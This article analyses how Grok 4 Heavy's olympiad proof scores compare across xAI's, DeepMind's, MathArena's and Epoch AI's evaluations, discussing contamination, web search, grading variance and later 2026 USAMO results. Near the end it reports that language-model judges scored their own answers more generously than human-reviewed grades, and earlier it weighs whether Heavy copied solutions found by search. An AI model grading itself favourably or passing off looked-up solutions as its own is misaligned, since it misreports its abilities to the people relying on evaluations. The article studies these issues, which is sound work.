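A total of 32 could be 21 points for the three problems that Heavy solved reliably, plus a 5 and a 6 on the two hard ones, which fits what xAI told Epoch AI about its own runs. xAI's average implies that Heavy succeeds on each hard problem 36% to 45% of the time. If the two results are independent, it would succeed on both in about one run in five to eight, so DeepMind may have happened to get a good run. The paper doesn't give marks for individual problems, so other splits are possible.

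The ranking also held up. xAI said Heavy led the 2025 USAMO, and it came first among 15 systems when a competitor's graders scored it. It finished 10 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and 3 ahead of the version of Deep Think that Google built for the IMO.

Scores for the same model can differ widely between evaluations, so the 76.2% doesn't show that xAI marked its model too strictly. DeepMind's graders gave o3 22 points out of 42 on these problems, while MathArena's gave it 9.1. The May version of DeepSeek-R1 got 0 from DeepMind and 12.6 from MathArena. Some of this must be luck, because DeepMind graded one attempt and MathArena averaged four. But differences of 12 or 13 points are larger than most of the gaps between models that people use these scores to measure.

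### Why did Heavy do so badly on the new problems?

Heavy earned 14 out of 126 points on the new problems and 3 out of 42 on the altered IMO problems. Three of the new problems count as zero only because Heavy returned no answer after at least three tries. Leaving them out raises the score on the new problems from 11.1% to 13.3%. Perfect proofs on all three would have raised it to only 27.8%, so the failed queries don't explain the gap.

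Grok 4 Heavy is built from copies of standard Grok 4, so it should do at least as well. But on the 24 problems from outside the USAMO, Heavy earned 17 points and standard Grok 4 earned 29. On the six USAMO problems, Heavy earned 32 and standard Grok 4 earned 10. Heavy's overall lead therefore comes entirely from the USAMO, the one contest whose solutions were available online in their original form.

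The DeepMind team suggests overfitting, meaning that a system became good at a particular set of problems without becoming equally good at similar ones. It names Grok 4 Heavy as the clearest case and sees a similar gap in o3. The term describes the pattern more than it explains it, since several things could have caused the gap.

Contaminated training data, the most obvious possible explanation for Grok 4 Heavy's gap, doesn't fit the results well. Standard Grok 4 had the same training but shows only a small gap, 23.8% against 17.5%. Running more copies might bring out a memorised proof that a single copy recalls only occasionally, but it should then also have helped at least a little on the new problems, and it didn't.

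DeepMind also tested standard Grok 4 on 400 olympiad problems with short answers, before and after changing names, numbers and phrasing. Its accuracy fell from 75.0% to 73.1%, a smaller drop than for o3, o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is some evidence that Grok 4 doesn't rely unusually heavily on memory, although recalling a proof is different from recalling an answer.

A subtler form of contamination could affect Heavy alone. *MathArena* also counts it as contamination when developers use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a system. If xAI had chosen how many agents to run, or how they compare their work, by checking what did best on the 2025 USAMO, Heavy's score would overstate its ability even if the training data contained no solutions. There is no direct evidence that xAI did this.

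**Web search** fits the numbers better. Heavy had no API, so DeepMind presumably used xAI's website or app, and the paper mentions "multiple paid accounts" in connection with a later attempt. Epoch AI had found the website's version very prone to search. A search would find complete solutions to a USAMO problem in its original wording but nothing for a new problem, and it might well miss the original of an altered IMO problem. If DeepMind ran standard Grok 4 through the API without search, that would also explain why the standard model shows so little of the pattern.

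The paper doesn't specify whether search was on during the test. Heavy lost 10 points even though full solutions to all six problems were easy to find, which counts against the idea that it copied them. The flawed proofs of hard problems that xAI showed Epoch AI are also evidence against copying, but they came from xAI's own runs, which may have used different settings. Search is probably the best single explanation for DeepMind's 76.2%, but it may have nothing to do with xAI's 61.9%.

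Chance and differences in difficulty also account for part of the gap. Suppose 32 points means Heavy solved or nearly solved five USAMO problems, and 14 points means it did the same for two of the 15 new problems it answered. If all 21 problems were equally hard for it, at least five of the seven successes would fall among the six USAMO problems about once in 180 times. The true odds are less extreme, partly because the paper picked Heavy out of 15 systems for having the widest gap.

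The USAMO problems also seem to have been easier for models generally, since 11 of the 15 systems scored higher on them than on the new problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data predates the contest, did about twice as well on the USAMO. A ratio of about two to one may therefore need no special explanation, but Grok 4 Heavy's ratio was nearly seven to one.

Google competes with xAI and advertises in its paper a lead of 42.4 percentage points over Heavy, the best non-Gemini model on these 30 problems. The description of the grading doesn't mention blinding. Google's graders had no obvious motive to be generous to Heavy on the USAMO, which makes that score more credible, but a low score on the new problems suited Google.

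The IMO gold version of Deep Think is a poor standard for how evenly a model should perform. The DeepMind team says the benchmark played a crucial role in developing it, and used the harder half to score 170 internal systems during development. By MathArena's definition, that could count as contamination of Google's own result.

A second run of Heavy with search turned off would have helped a great deal. On 13 August, DeepMind tried to test the model further on two sets of problems. It got answers to only 5 of the 30 easier proof problems after three attempts, and to 117 of the 400 short-answer problems, and gave up on both sets.

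### MathArena's test on the 2025 IMO

The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad took place in July, after Grok 4's release, so the problems could not have been in its training data. MathArena graded several models on them, including Grok 4, but could not test Grok 4 Heavy, which had no API.

MathArena used a method somewhat like Heavy's, called best-of-n selection. For each submission, the model wrote 32 answers and then compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Only the winning answer went to the human graders. MathArena repeated this four times per problem, so the 24 graded solutions came from 768 attempts. In earlier work, the team had found that the method almost doubled models' scores on proofs.

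Grok 4 scored 11.9%, or 5 points out of 42. Many of its answers were extremely short, and most of those that lost in the tournament stated a final answer with no justification. xAI then supplied a short prompt that it had used in training. This prompt produced longer answers that looked more like proofs, and the score rose to about 21%. MathArena published both results, but the second isn't directly comparable with the other models' scores because their developers didn't supply prompts.

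Even with the new prompt, none of Grok 4's solutions earned more than 3 points out of 7, so its score was all partial credit. Epoch AI says a person with such marks probably wouldn't know how to solve the problems. Most of the other models also did badly. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* reports that none of the five models it lists, including Grok 4, produced a completely correct solution. This slightly overstates the failure, because Epoch AI records full marks for Gemini 2.5 Pro on two of its four attempts at Problem 3. The best scores MathArena has since recorded on this IMO are just under 40%.

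The difficulty of the problems makes the result look worse for Grok 4. Even with 32 tries per submission, standard Grok 4 never got close to a full solution on any of the first five problems of this IMO, though Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, considered them all easier than a USAMO polynomial problem that Heavy reportedly solved every time. According to Epoch AI, he rated the five IMO problems between 5 and 25 and the polynomial problem 30, on a scale where 50 is "brutal".

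The IMO result is good evidence about standard Grok 4 but weaker evidence about Heavy. The method, a tournament among 32 answers, resembles the rough substitute for Heavy that xAI had suggested to Epoch AI, and generating 32 answers takes more computation than Heavy uses, by Musk's estimate. But a tournament can only pick an existing answer, so it has little to choose from if nearly all 32 lack a proof. Heavy's agents exchange ideas, so they might still put a proof together in that case.

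Outside tests gave standard Grok 4 fairly similar scores on proofs: 23.8% from DeepMind on the USAMO, 17.5% on the new problems, and 12% or 21% from MathArena on the IMO. All are well below the 37.5% that xAI reported for it on the USAMO. Two professional mathematicians whom Epoch AI hired to try the model came to a similar view. Bartosz Naskręcki found that it tended to give very short answers and that its reasoning was often "full of gaps" even when he coaxed it to explain. Greta Panova described its style as "mastering handwaving and proofs by intimidation".

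Google and OpenAI announced that month that their unreleased systems had solved five of the six IMO problems, a score of 83% and enough for a gold medal. Musk responded that this was "already borderline trivial for AI". *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* replied by citing Grok 4's score of 11.9%.

Selection also complicates any comparison with students. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* argues that a head-to-head contest isn't entirely fair when a model can write many solutions and submit the one it rates highest. The same objection applies to Heavy's USAMO score, since a student works alone and submits one set of answers.

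### Problems with short answers

Grok 4's results held up much better on tests that grade only the final answer. It averaged 90.4% in MathArena's tests on four student contests from 2025, against 91.3% for GPT-5, which came out a month later. On DeepMind's test of altered short-answer problems, Grok 4 scored 73.1%, the highest of any non-Google model. These results make it hard to argue that memorisation explains Grok 4's mathematical performance as a whole. They are also consistent with the training xAI described, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

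FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, is useful here because nearly all its problems are private. On its three lower tiers, standard Grok 4 scored 12% and 14% in two runs, behind only o4-mini among the models Epoch AI had run. It solved six problems that none of the others had. On Tier 4, which has research-level problems that can take experts weeks, it solved one out of 48, and other models had already solved that one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, connection errors caused eight of the 48 attempts to fail. Because time was short, Epoch AI scored them as they stood instead of repeating them.

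Epoch AI later gave the Tier 4 test to Heavy, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes how staff typed the problems into each model's web app and graded the answers by hand. All three models could search the web and run code. Search was legitimate because the problems weren't public and looking up research papers is part of the task. GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%, and Deep Think solved five. Epoch AI's summary says that Heavy "lags", which means it solved four or fewer.

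On this test, Heavy could use its strength in finding literature but could not look up the solutions, and it came last of the three. The differences are small, however. Epoch AI considers the gap between the top two statistically insignificant, and a second run of GPT-5 Pro again solved six problems, but not the same six. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems, which might have favoured GPT-5 Pro, but five of the eight problems it solved at least once were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen.

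Some of the problems were also faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems out of the original 50 in Tier 4. Heavy's result on the old version therefore supports only the rough conclusion that it wasn't ahead of its closest competitors on unseen problems. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 38% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

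### The 2026 USAMO

Scores on the USAMO itself have risen even further. In May 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on that year's contest, or about 41 of 42 points, and that GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 74.4%. The open-weight model DeepSeek-v4-Pro scored 60.7%, close to the 61.9% xAI had claimed for Grok 4 Heavy ten months earlier, though the problems and graders were different. None of the seven models in the paper's main table is from xAI, although Grok 4 had once led MathArena's overall ranking.

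MathArena warns that a contest this small can show the field's progress but can't reliably rank models. This limitation affects most of the comparisons in xAI's 2025 chart, though it hardly matters for the difference between 98% and 62%.

The grading had also changed, with a jury of language models scoring the answers before human review. The review changed little, leaving GPT-5.4's score at 95.2% and raising those of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6 percentage points each. A jury with cautious rules had evidently become a good substitute for human graders.

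Using a single model as the judge was still risky in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had a reviewed score of 47.0%, but Gemini alone would have given it 66.1%, and Claude would have given itself 58.9%. Gemini would also have raised its own score from 74.4% to 85.7%. GPT-5.4's grades, however, matched the reviewed scores almost exactly. The choice of judge could therefore move a USAMO score by 19 percentage points, more than the 12.5 points by which Heavy led Deep Think in xAI's chart.
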